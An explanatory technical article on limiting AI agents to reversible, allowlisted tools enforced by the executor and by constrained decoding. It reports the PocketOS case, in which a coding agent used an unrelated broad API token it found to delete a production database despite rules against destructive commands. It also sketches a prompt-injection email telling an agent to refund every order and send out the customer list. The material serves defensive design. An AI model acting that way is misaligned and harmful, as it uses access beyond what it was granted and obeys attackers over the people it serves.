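# Restricting AI agents to vetted, reversible tools through constrained function calling

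## Background: how agents act through tools, and what it means to undo an action

An AI agent is a language model together with software that carries out what the model writes. The agent acts through tools, which are functions its developers expose to it. One tool may read a file, another send an email, and another delete a database. In a well-documented case from April 2026, an agent deleted a company's production database. Developers can limit such damage by giving an agent only tools whose effects somebody can undo, and by making it unable to call anything else.

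### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, the editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a staging environment, which engineers keep separate from the live system for testing. The founder, Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, the agent hit a credential mismatch, looked for an API token (a string of characters that authorises requests to a service) and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, which took nine seconds to delete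 the production database and the backups on the same storage volume.

Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirming the request but disputing parts of Crane's account. Crane had written that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offers narrower tokens and that this one had account-wide scope, the broadest available. He conceded that Railway's token-creation flow made the broad token the easiest to get. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that a token made for managing domains could delete a database.

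Crane first thought his newest usable backup was three months old, and he spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway had separate off-site copies. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday.

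Abdelwahab's post also says that when a person deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and the person could cancel it until then. The same deletion through the API took effect immediately, and the customer could not undo it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

The agent was operating under written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it quoted one of these rules and listed the ways it had broken them. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model composes such an explanation after the event. It is better evidence of the rule's wording. The quoted sentence forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands", which are commands to a version-control program, but the agent made the deletion through a web request.

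### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software has to turn that text into actions, which it does in a loop.

OpenAI's guide *Function calling* uses a weather tool as its example. The developer's program first sends the model the user's request and a description of the tool. The description contains a name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what the tool is for, and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool takes and the values it allows. The schema specifies a location, as text, and units, which must be either celsius or fahrenheit. If the user asks about the weather in Paris, the model can respond with a tool call, which is a short structured text that gives the tool's name and Paris as the location. Ordinary software outside the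 model, called the executor, reads the call, runs the function and gets back a temperature. The program then sends the model the conversation again with the result added, and the model writes either another call or an answer for the user. An agent repeats this loop many times on a long task.

Because the executor runs the calls that the model writes, it is the natural place to refuse one. The sample code in OpenAI's guide does a simple version of this. It runs `get_weather` or `send_email` when the model calls them and raises an error for any other name. The model sees only a tool's description and results, never its code, so it cannot check that a tool named `archive` archives files rather than deleting them.

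The executor does not always belong to the developer. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the developer usually learns of such a call only after it has finished. Many agents also get tools from outside parties through the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard by which agents discover and call tools that servers offer. Under its July 2026 specification, tools are "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and invoke them automatically. The specification recommends, but does not strictly require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

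Tools also differ in how much they can do. `get_weather` can do one thing, while a command shell runs whatever commands the model passes to it. The PocketOS agent didn't need a tool for deleting volumes because it sent its request with curl, a standard command-line program for making web requests.

### Allowlists and the principles of 1975

An allowlist is a list of permitted tools, and the executor refuses anything not on it. A blocklist lists what is forbidden and permits everything else. If an allowlist omits a useful tool, the agent fails at a task and somebody complains, whereas if a blocklist omits a dangerous command, probably nobody notices until an agent runs it. For example, a blocklist written with shell commands in mind might well cover the ones that erase files and drop database tables, but still allow a destructive web request to a hosting company.

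Computer security settled half a century ago on a preference for listing what is allowed over listing what is forbidden. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credited to a 1965 suggestion. They called this principle fail-safe defaults, and it is also known as default denial. They reasoned that a mistake in a system of permissions tends to refuse legitimate access, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a system of exclusions tends to allow access that goes unnoticed.

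Two more of their eight principles bear on agents. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise least privilege as working "with the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". The PocketOS token clearly breaches this principle, since managing domains does not require the power to delete databases. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. An allowlist of tools achieves this only if every route from the agent to the outside world passes through the executor and the executor can determine what each call will do. Including a shell on the list defeats it, because the executor checks only that the agent may use the shell, not what the command will do. Developers can also enforce the list a step earlier through constrained decoding, which stops the model from writing the name of an unlisted tool.

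### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An allowlist determines which tools an agent can call. In the approach examined here, whether a tool belongs on the list depends on what people can do if a call turns out to be a mistake.

An action is reversible if someone who already has the authority to do so can restore the earlier state exactly. For example, editing a saved file is reversible if the old version is kept. An action is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state exactly but a further action can offset its effects with a bounded loss. For example, a traveller can cancel a hotel booking and pay a fee. An action is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state or offset the action's effects. Sending an email is a common example, because the recipient can still remember the message after it is deleted.

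Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, put these classes in algebraic form. An action *a* is reversible when there is an inverse action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id,

which means that doing *a* and then its inverse leaves the world as if neither had happened. For a compensable action no such inverse exists, but some further action brings the world to a state that still satisfies what the user wants. They add a class for actions that only read, where there is nothing to undo. From this they define the reversibility ratio of a task, ρ(*T*), as the share of the available tools that either only read or are reversible. An agent with nothing but reversible and read-only tools has a ratio of 1. The ratio counts tools and not calls, so an agent with one irreversible tool among fifty scores 0.98 even if it uses that tool all day.

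Researchers disagree about how to classify sending an email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in the most severe of their five classes, even where the sender can delete the stored message. They differ largely because the classifications serve different purposes. Zhai and colleagues want an agent that can handle a user's change of mind halfway through a task, and a correction is often enough for that. The stricter view is right for someone who wants to bound the harm from a bad tool call, because a correction can't undo the disclosure of a customer list that a stranger has already read.

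The difference between restoring and compensating can be very small. Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a common small database, and then dropped it. This left behind an empty internal bookkeeping table. Few users would mind, but the database had not returned exactly to its earlier state, so dropping the table counts as compensation under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions.

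They set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action ran. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. For example, an audit log may preserve every old value, but the actor may still be unable to restore them.

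By this standard the PocketOS deletion was not reversible, even though the data was recovered. Railway held a record, which met the first condition, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore the data, so Crane had to wait for Railway to do it. By then the deletion had already affected outsiders. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. If the API had applied the dashboard's 48-hour delay, Crane could have cancelled the deletion himself before any data disappeared. Deleting the same volume was thus reversible for two days through the dashboard but not through the API, so a tool's name is a poor guide to whether its action can be undone.

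### Earlier work on undoing actions

The question of what it means to undo an action predates language models. In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, researchers call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *POLAR*). Classical planners work from a formal description of each action's preconditions and effects, so a program can search for a way to undo an action without performing the action first.

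Database researchers encountered the problem of undoing actions in long-running jobs. An ordinary transaction either completes or has no effect, but it may lock the data it touches until it finishes, which is impractical when a job runs for hours. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits the job into short transactions and pairs each with a compensating one. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order. For example, a travel system that has booked a flight but fails to book the hotel cancels the flight. Other users or programs may already have seen the intermediate states, so compensation is not guaranteed to restore the original state exactly. Modern transaction systems for agents draw heavily on this design.

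In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers have tried to learn from experience which actions can be undone. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy, alongside the one for the task, only to return to the starting state. When its estimated chance of getting back fell too low, the system stopped the attempt. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to predict which of two observations came first. They reasoned that if the order is obvious, the step between them is probably hard to undo. Another line of work, from 2018, lowered the program's reward when an action reduced the range of states it could still reach, to discourage needless side effects.

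Tool-using agents usually lack what these methods require. Planning requires a complete description of what each action does, but Crane did not know what his token could do. Learned resets require many attempts, and nobody can repeatedly delete a live database to measure how often it can be restored. Sagas are easier to apply because a person writes the compensations by hand, although that person can get them wrong.

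Developers can contain an agent's mistakes in three main ways, which they can combine. They can exclude irreversible tools. They can make the effects of the agent's actions recoverable at run time, by delaying them or by saving what an undo would require. Or they can check each call with a gate that lets it run, refuses it or asks a person. In the PocketOS case, excluding irreversible tools would have left the agent without a shell, and so unable to use a stray token. The 48-hour delay that Railway added to its API that week would have made the deletion of the production database recoverable. A gate would have had to recognise that a single web request would delete the database before the request was sent.

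## The case for a list of reversible tools only

The case for excluding irreversible tools is that people can check a short list of tools far more thoroughly than they can check a model's judgment. By excluding these tools, developers limit the agent's possible actions before it runs, while they still have time to read code and run tests. If they leave an irreversible tool on the list, the model has to judge correctly every time it could call that tool, often just after reading text that a stranger wrote.

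### Why check the tools and not the model

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, whose probability depends on what the model is reading. The paper gives the example of a guard that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an agent that made 100 unauthorised requests would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can raise those odds by searching for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%. An executor that refuses unlisted tools has no such error rate, because it checks each tool's name against a list and the same name always gets the same result.

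Agents read untrusted text such as emails and web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions there in the hope that the model will follow them. This is called prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against it. The paper recommends agents that cannot do arbitrary tasks, so that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action even if it deceives the model. In one of the strictest designs, the action selector, the model only translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. The paper's example is a customer service chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the right settings page.

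A list of reversible tools is looser than that. The model still reads the results of its calls, so an injected instruction can steer it from one permitted call to another, but people can undo whatever it does. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon researchers built for running agents. The paper assumes that the attack has succeeded and that the model does whatever the attacker's text tells it to, and then examines what the agent's permissions still allow.

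Allowing only reversible tools also reduces what developers have to check. An agent with six tools can make ten calls in 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) different sequences, even before counting different arguments, which is too many to test. But if each tool's undo works, every sequence can be undone too (the proof is below), so developers only have to check the six tools.

Zhai and colleagues argue that only a change of tools, not a better model, better planning or a better prompt, can make an agent's actions easier to undo. Still, a better model would make fewer mistakes that need undoing, so their argument is weaker where mistakes are rare and minor.

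### Drawing up the list

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle customers' emails. The agent reads each email, looks up the order and prepares whatever the customer needs. Everything it writes goes to the support staff, because any direct reply to a customer could disclose information, whichever tools the agent had.

The developers begin with an inventory of every function the executor could run for the agent. The shop's software offers seven: `get_order`, `add_note`, `change_address`, `send_email`, `issue_refund`, `delete_customer` and `run_sql`. The inventory should also include any credentials the agent might find, because the PocketOS agent used a token nobody had meant to give it.

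Next they rate each tool by the worst thing a successful call could do. `get_order` only reads, and staff can delete a note created by `add_note`. `change_address` overwrites the old address, which staff can restore only if someone kept a copy. `send_email` is irreversible, and after a refund the shop can only ask for its money back. `delete_customer` destroys the record, and `run_sql` passes free-form commands to the database, so it gets the rating of the worst command anyone could write. Two of the seven tools are read-only or reversible, which gives a reversibility ratio of 2/7, or about 0.29.

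A tool's side effects count towards its reversibility rating. If the shop's software automatically emails the customer whenever an address changes, `change_address` also sends information to someone outside the shop. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications like this and rate only the address change. A stricter reviewer would call the tool irreversible until the shop holds each notification for a support worker's approval. Waghmare and Sufi do, however, treat any call they do not recognise as irreversible.

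People who rate a tool's reversibility by hand can miss an effect, so Eisenach and colleagues have L3M compute the rating. A tool's code can reach the outside world only through declared kinds of effect, such as writing files or fetching web pages. Each kind is rated on a four-step scale from read-only to irreversible, and the tool gets the worst rating among the effects it uses. The developer may declare the tool less reversible than its computed rating, but L3M won't start if they declare it more reversible. Any kind of effect rated "reversible" must come with a machine-checked proof that undoing an operation restores the previous state.

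L3M also lets agents use some irreversible tools without review if a person has limited the tools' reach in advance, for example by naming the servers to which an agent may push code. Eisenach and colleagues call both these limited tools and reversible tools "tame". A list of reversible tools only would exclude the limited ones.

The developers then drop each irreversible tool or replace it with a reversible one. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. The system blocks actions that can't be undone and, where possible, substitutes reversible ones. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume instead.

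The shop makes three replacements:

- `draft_email` replaces `send_email`. It saves a message that a support worker can read, correct and send.
- `hold_refund` replaces `issue_refund`. It marks a refund as pending for 48 hours, during which any support worker can cancel it and no money moves. A finance clerk then releases the payment.
- `search_orders` replaces the everyday uses of `run_sql`. It runs one fixed query with blanks for a name, a date or an order number.

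The shop could have let a timer release the refunds. That would have saved the clerk time, but it would also have paid out mistaken refunds whenever nobody checked the queue within 48 hours.

`delete_customer` has no good reversible replacement. The shop could give the agent a tool that archives the record instead, but customers who ask for deletion usually want their data gone, so the agent has to leave those requests to a person.

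Even a well-chosen tool can do harm if it accepts any argument, so the developers also restrict the arguments. `hold_refund` allows one hold per order, for no more than the customer paid. `change_address` works only before the warehouse starts packing the order, because restoring the old address will not bring back a parcel that has shipped. `draft_email` takes the recipient from the order record, so the agent cannot address a draft to a stranger. It also accepts only plain text without links, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a link in an agent's output can carry private data to whoever controls the linked site.

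Each of these rules describes what the tool accepts. Waghmare and Sufi explain that a rule that looks for dangerous words would be weaker, because a database command that begins with SELECT looks like a read but can call a function that changes data. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) similarly recommends that agents' tools in general be read-only by default, and that those that act be limited to narrow, reversible operations.

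### Building the undo into the tool

`change_address` still has no undo, because it destroys the information an undo would need. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) solve this problem in *CoAgent* when they build the tool. CoAgent lets several agents work on one system at the same time, and it needs to undo changes because two agents may make theirs in the wrong order.

Every CoAgent tool has three parts. `prepare` runs immediately before the action and saves everything the undo will need. `exec` performs the action. `reverse` is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state, and CoAgent can run it at any time without calling the model. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a command that deletes a whole database. Nothing could reconstruct the data after the deletion, so `prepare` first copies the database's structure and all its rows, and `reverse` loads them back.

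The shop can build `change_address` the same way:

- `prepare` saves the order number and the current address.
- `exec` writes the new address.
- `reverse` writes the old address back, provided the order still shows the address that `exec` wrote.

The condition in `reverse` keeps the undo from overwriting a correction someone has made to the address in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of undo on a small database. When someone had changed the same row after the agent did, the undo matched no rows and left the newer value in place.

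Undoing `add_note` means deleting the note, which requires its number. If the database assigns the number during `exec`, a crash before the number is saved could leave a note in place with no record that the agent wrote it. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in L3M, where performing an action and recording its result are separate operations. The shop can close most of this gap by having `prepare` choose the number and save it before `exec` runs. The same method stops a retry from creating a second note or a second refund hold.

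Saving the earlier state helps only if the save succeeds, so the executor has to confirm the save before running `exec`. Waghmare and Sufi examined four cases in which their test system could not save a copy of a file. In all four, the rating went back to irreversible and the system withheld the edit.

The copies must also last until someone notices a mistake. CoAgent clears its saved state when an agent's session commits because it no longer needs that state. The shop may not learn of a wrong address until the customer complains, so it should keep the old addresses for longer.

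Restoring a saved copy can't undo every action. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before every destructive action, such as overwriting a file or writing to a database. The paper warns that this works only for things the system controls, and recommends that a person approve irreversible actions outside it, such as sending an email. A snapshot can therefore make `change_address` reversible, but not `send_email`.

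### Testing the undo and refusing everything else

An undo that nobody has tested may not work. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends two ways to test one. In property-based testing, the developer states a property that should always hold, and a program generates many cases to try to find a counterexample. For the shop, the property is that calling `change_address` and then its `reverse` leaves the order exactly as it was. Fuzzing sends a tool random or malformed arguments to see what it accepts.

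The tests should vary the starting state as well as the arguments. Waghmare and Sufi tested the standard way to undo a commit in Git, the version-control program. Normally it restored everything they measured, but when they started from an unfinished merge, it restored the files and lost the markers that record the merge. A developer who tested only the ordinary case would have called the tool reversible. The shop should likewise try orders with no address on file, orders split into several parcels and addresses in other scripts.

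The developers also have to decide what "exactly as it was" covers. Waghmare and Sufi compared the files, the latest commit and the staged changes in Git, but not timestamps. The shop could reasonably ignore the time of an order's last edit, unless another program uses that time to decide which orders to pack first.

A proof covers every case in its model of the tool, including bad cases that tests can miss. Eisenach and colleagues caution that proving an undo correct does not prove that the real file system or database behaves like the model.

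Once the tools have passed vetting, the executor refuses any call to a tool that is not on the list or whose arguments break the rules. Developers can also leave excluded tools out of the descriptions sent to the model, as L3M does, and combine this with constrained decoding.

Chen and colleagues' system, STRATUS, comes close to this but keeps one general-purpose tool. The tool turns an agent's plain-language instruction into a command for Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing cloud services, and checks the command against rules. The rules block certain deletions, interactive sessions, and pipes and other ways of chaining commands. Chen and colleagues block chaining because there are too many possible combinations to verify, while a single command is easy to check. They admit that their rules may not catch every destructive action. The shop avoids this problem by having no tool that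 takes free-form commands.

The finished arrangement looks like this:

| Tool | Status | How staff undo it, or who takes the step instead |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Allowed | Only reads |
| `search_orders` | Allowed | Only reads, through a fixed query |
| `draft_email` | Allowed | Delete the draft |
| `add_note` | Allowed | Delete the note |
| `change_address` | Allowed before packing | Write the saved address back |
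| `hold_refund` | Allowed up to the price paid | Cancel the hold |
| `send_email` | Excluded | A support worker reads the draft and sends it |
| `issue_refund` | Excluded | A finance clerk releases the held refund |
| `delete_customer` | Excluded | The shop's privacy officer deletes the record |
| `run_sql` | Excluded | An engineer runs the query |

The reversibility ratio of the agent's tools is now 1. Staff perform the excluded steps from their own accounts, and the agent's account can't perform them. Suppose a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund every order and send the customer list to an outside address. If the model obeys, the shop ends up with a queue of pending refunds and perhaps some odd draft emails to its own customers. The customer list isn't leaked unless a support worker sends one of those drafts without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that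 tired or overloaded people do approve unsafe actions.

### What the list guarantees

Write *s*₀ for the state of the shop's data before the agent starts. The agent makes *n* calls, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, and each call takes the data from one state to the next, so that *s*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ₋₁). Suppose every call has an inverse *b*ᵢ that works in the state the call leaves behind:

*b*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ) = *s*ᵢ₋₁.

Then undoing the calls in reverse order restores the starting state:

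*b*₁(*b*₂(… *b*ₙ(*s*ₙ) …)) = *s*₀.

The proof is by induction on the number of calls. With no calls there is nothing to undo. Suppose the claim holds for every sequence of *n* − 1 calls. After *n* calls the data is in state *s*ₙ, and undoing the last call gives *b*ₙ(*s*ₙ) = *s*ₙ₋₁. This is the state after the first *n* − 1 calls, and by assumption undoing those calls in reverse order restores *s*₀.

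The inverse has to work only in the state its own call produced. Zhai and colleagues' definition is stricter, requiring the inverse to work from any starting state. The weaker condition is easier to meet because `prepare` can store what this particular undo needs. L3M's proofs use almost the same condition, and an operation there does not run if the data no longer matches the expected state.

The order in which an agent's calls are undone matters. Suppose the agent changes the address on a parcel from Elm Street to Oak Road and then to Mill Lane. A simple undo writes back the address that each call replaced, so undoing the second call and then the first restores Elm Street. Undoing them in the original order would leave the parcel addressed to Oak Road. STRATUS avoids this error by keeping its actions on a stack and always undoing the most recent one first.

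The proof depends on five assumptions:

- Every action passes through the list. If the agent finds a stray token and can reach the internet, the proof covers nothing it does that way. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that rules applied only to tool calls can leave such gaps.
- The labels are right for every argument the executor accepts. One address that `reverse` garbles is enough to break the chain, and no set of tests tries them all.
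- No outsider observes the changes. Staff can cancel a pending refund, but a customer who has seen it in an online account may already have spent the money.
- Nobody else writes to the same data between a call and its undo. STRATUS enforces this among its agents by letting only one of them make changes at a time. The shop cannot lock its staff out of an order for two days.
- Somebody still has the authority and the time to undo. The staff must keep their rights to the records, and the shop must keep the saved addresses.

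Staff can be sure of reversing a series of actions only until the earliest deadline among them. If the agent holds a refund at nine on Monday morning and changes an address on Tuesday, staff can be sure of reversing both only until nine on Wednesday, when the clerk may release the refund. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell run by a language model, proposes that every service return the conditions for undoing a call along with its result. A service that relies on several others would combine their conditions, for instance by passing on the earliest deadline.

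None of the five assumptions is about the model. Even if it misreads an email or follows an attacker's instructions, the staff can still restore the data. This is the main attraction of exclusion, since the developers and staff can check the tools, accounts and deadlines themselves.

The guarantee covers only the data, and it takes effect only after staff notice the mistake and act. Until then, things can be worse than when the agent started. Chen and colleagues give an example from STRATUS, which scores the severity of a fault by counting alerts, broken service commitments and lost capacity. An agent attempts a repair with a faulty software image, and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30. The undo brings it back to 15, but anyone using the service during the attempt had worse service than before the repair began.

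### What an undo adds to an agent's work

Undo can also make an agent more capable by letting it return to a clean state after a failed attempt and try again. Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with the model GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents fix faults in a running cloud system. STRATUS solved nine problems when it could undo failed attempts and retry, three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had a single attempt. Without undo, failed repairs had left the cloud system harder to fix.

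On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems with or without undo. Restarting the failing component was enough to solve eight of these. Undo seems to help most when a wrong attempt does lasting damage.

Lyu and colleagues compared narrow tools to a shell on 71 AIOpsLab tasks. A second agent, which could inspect the system but not change it, built the tools as the first agent needed them. It built 13 tools for reading and 12 for making changes, and all 12 had an executable `reverse`. The agent with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with the same model and a shell. Lyu and colleagues think the tools helped mainly by suggesting where to look. For example, a tool that lists each service's ports prompts the agent to compare them. Much of the gain may therefore have come from the second agent's knowledge of the system rather than from the ability to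 undo changes.

Eisenach and colleagues found the opposite on 37 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. Their agent's success rate was 41.7% with a shell and 27.0% with only tame tools, even though some of the tame tools were irreversible. Lyu and colleagues' agent built new tools as tasks came up, whereas the tame tools in L3M were mostly a fixed set. L3M's agents could write small programs as extra tools, but these added only about three percentage points.

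## How constrained function calling holds an agent to the list

The online shop now has six permitted tools. Its developers can enforce that list at three points: when they tell the model which tools exist, while the model writes a call, and when the executor receives the call. The guarantee depends on the executor's check. The other two mainly reduce how often the executor has to reject a call, and they can also change the agent's behavior in ways the developers did not intend.

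### Three places to enforce the list

| Place | What the developers do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools shown to the model | Leave excluded tools out of the descriptions | The model writes an excluded or invented name anyway |
| Decoder | Block any text that would not form a permitted call | The model makes a different permitted call, which may be the wrong one |
| Executor | Refuse any call that breaks the list or the argument rules | The agent wastes a turn, and wrong but permitted calls still run |

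A model that has seen no description of `send_email` is less likely to call it, but it can still write the name. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, found that small models often write plausible tool names that are not on the list they were given. They think these names follow naming conventions in the models' training data. A name as common as `send_email` is easy to guess, and a malicious email could also supply it.

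Models also choose more accurately from a shorter list of tools, so OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

A model can be shown tools that it is not allowed to call. OpenAI's `allowed_tools` setting, for example, limits calls to a subset of the tools in the request, but the developer still sends the full list every time. Keeping the list unchanged saves money because OpenAI can reuse its earlier processing of the prompt. Another OpenAI feature, tool search, lets the model load more tool descriptions partway through a task. The executor therefore needs its own fixed list of permitted tools and should not accept a call just because the model has been shown the tool.

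### From schema to token mask

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software called the decoder picks one, either the most probable or a random draw. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the decoder may pick, without changing the model.

The process has four steps:

1. Before the model starts writing, software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid text. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI explaining that the company converts each schema into a context-free grammar, a type of grammar that can handle nested brackets.
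2. At each step, the software tests every token in the vocabulary. A token passes if the text so far, with that token added, could still grow into a valid text. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the result as a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per token.
3. The decoder sets the probability of every token that failed to zero.
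4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and picks a token.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the last two steps as a formula. If *s* is the text so far and *t* is a permitted next token, then

*P*_C(*t* | *s*) = *P*(*t* | *s*) / *Z*(*s*),

where *Z*(*s*) is the total probability the model gave to all permitted tokens. For any other token, *P*_C is zero.

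The schema for `get_weather` allows only "celsius" or "fahrenheit" as units. After the model writes the opening quotation mark of that argument, the mask blocks every token that doesn't begin one of those two words, so the model can't write "kelvin", no matter how probable that word is.

Constrained function calling holds an agent to the list only if the grammar is correct. Maninger and colleagues wrote rules that confine models to valid web requests, and tested them with 125 examples that the rules should accept or reject. Details such as a quotation mark inside a piece of text mattered, because in their experiments the models ended up using any loophole in the rules.

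### Where the blocked probability goes

Suppose a customer asks the shop to confirm a delivery date. In choosing its next step, the model gives `send_email` a probability of 0.55, `draft_email` 0.25, `search_orders` 0.05 and "no tool" 0.15. For simplicity, each option here is a single token.

`send_email` is not on the list, so the decoder blocks it. The other three add up to 0.45, and the decoder divides each by that sum. If the grammar also leaves out "no tool", only 0.30 remains to divide by:

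| Option | No mask | `send_email` blocked | `send_email` and "no tool" blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_email` | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| `draft_email` | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| `search_orders` | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| No tool | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0 |

With only `send_email` blocked, the most likely result is a draft, which is what the developers wanted. In the last column, the model has to call a tool even if none fits.

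If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, the agent should call no tool and leave the request to a person, because `delete_customer` is not on the list. Researchers call this abstention. Each tool the developers exclude increases the number of requests the agent should decline, so an agent with a short list needs to be better at abstaining than an agent with every tool.

Real tool names usually take several tokens, and the mask tests only one token at a time. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong when a model completes a line of code to find the rank of a matrix, using version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The model gives a probability of 57.44% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, and 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`. It gives only 0.20% to `matrix_power`, a valid function that does something else.

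The decoder lets the model write `matrix` because some valid names begin that way. After `matrix_`, the model assigns 99.59% probability to `rank`, which the mask blocks, and most of the remaining probability to `power`. So the decoder produces `matrix_power` 57.70% of the time and the correct function only 20.12% of the time.

If the decoder had instead removed `matrix_rank` from the list of complete names and rescaled the rest, the chance of starting with `matrix` would have dropped from 60.46% to 0.55%. Li and colleagues' method approximates this by backtracking. When the mask removes most of the probability, the decoder will probably go back and resample an earlier token. In their code completion tests, the method improved accuracy over ordinary constrained decoding by up to 361% on artificial examples and up to 39% on examples from real code.

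The same thing could happen with tool names. Suppose the shop let the agent delete its own notes with a tool called `delete_note`. A model that was about to call `delete_customer` would write `delete_`, and the only permitted continuation would be `note`. Developers can reduce this risk by giving permitted tools names that begin differently from those of excluded tools.

However, all tool calls begin with the same opening text. Some systems let the model write freely and apply the grammar only from a certain point. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method of this kind, in which a trigger token switches the constraint on. If opening a tool call is the trigger, the model in the example opens a call with probability 0.85, after which "no tool" is no longer available. The 0.55 probability that the grammar blocks then all goes to the other two tools, raising `draft_email` to 0.71 and `search_orders`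 to 0.14, while "no tool" stays at 0.15 instead of rising to 0.33.

The shop could add a seventh tool that only passes the request to a support worker. The model could then still decline if it has already opened a call and its first choice is blocked.

### What strict mode guarantees

OpenAI added this kind of enforcement to its API in August 2024 (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*). OpenAI and Anthropic now offer it for tool calls as "strict mode", which developers turn on for each tool.

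Anthropic guarantees in its guide *Strict tool use* that the arguments follow the schema and that the tool's name is always valid. A name is valid if it belongs to a tool the developer provided or one that Anthropic runs on its own servers. If the shop turned on Anthropic's web search, the model could call it even though it is not among the shop's six tools. The API rejects any request that sets strict mode on Anthropic's computer-use or browser toolsets.

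OpenAI words its guarantee more narrowly. With strict mode on, calls "reliably adhere to the function schema", which covers the arguments. A separate setting, `tool_choice`, controls which tools the model may call and whether it must call one:

| Setting | What the model may do |
|---|---|
| `auto` (the default) | Call no tool, one tool or several |
| `required` | Call at least one tool |
| A named function | Call exactly that function |
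| Allowed tools | Call only tools from a given subset |
| `none` | Call no tool |

The `required` setting has the effect shown in the last column of the probability table. A developer might choose it because the agent too often replies with text when it should act, but the agent can then no longer decline.

Strict mode can also be off without the developer noticing. If the developer doesn't specify it, OpenAI's Responses API tries to convert the schema to a form that strict mode supports. If that fails, it falls back to "best-effort" calling, and the only sign is `strict: false` in the response. The older Chat Completions API leaves strict mode off by default. OpenAI also turns strict mode off for calls made by a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) when it makes several in one turn.

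Even with strict mode on, a response may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing, as OpenAI warns in *Structured Outputs*.

Providers also differ in which rules a schema can enforce. OpenAI supports ranges for numbers and patterns for text, such as a rule that a username must start with "@", but not on fine-tuned models. Amazon's cloud service AWS doesn't support limits on numbers, according to its *Structured output* page. Databricks, a data platform, doesn't support patterns in function definitions or enforce limits on length and size, according to its *Structured outputs* page. As of November 2025, Anthropic's models supported simple patterns but not number ranges or limits on text length, according to the code of *claude-agent 0.2.25*, a third-party library.

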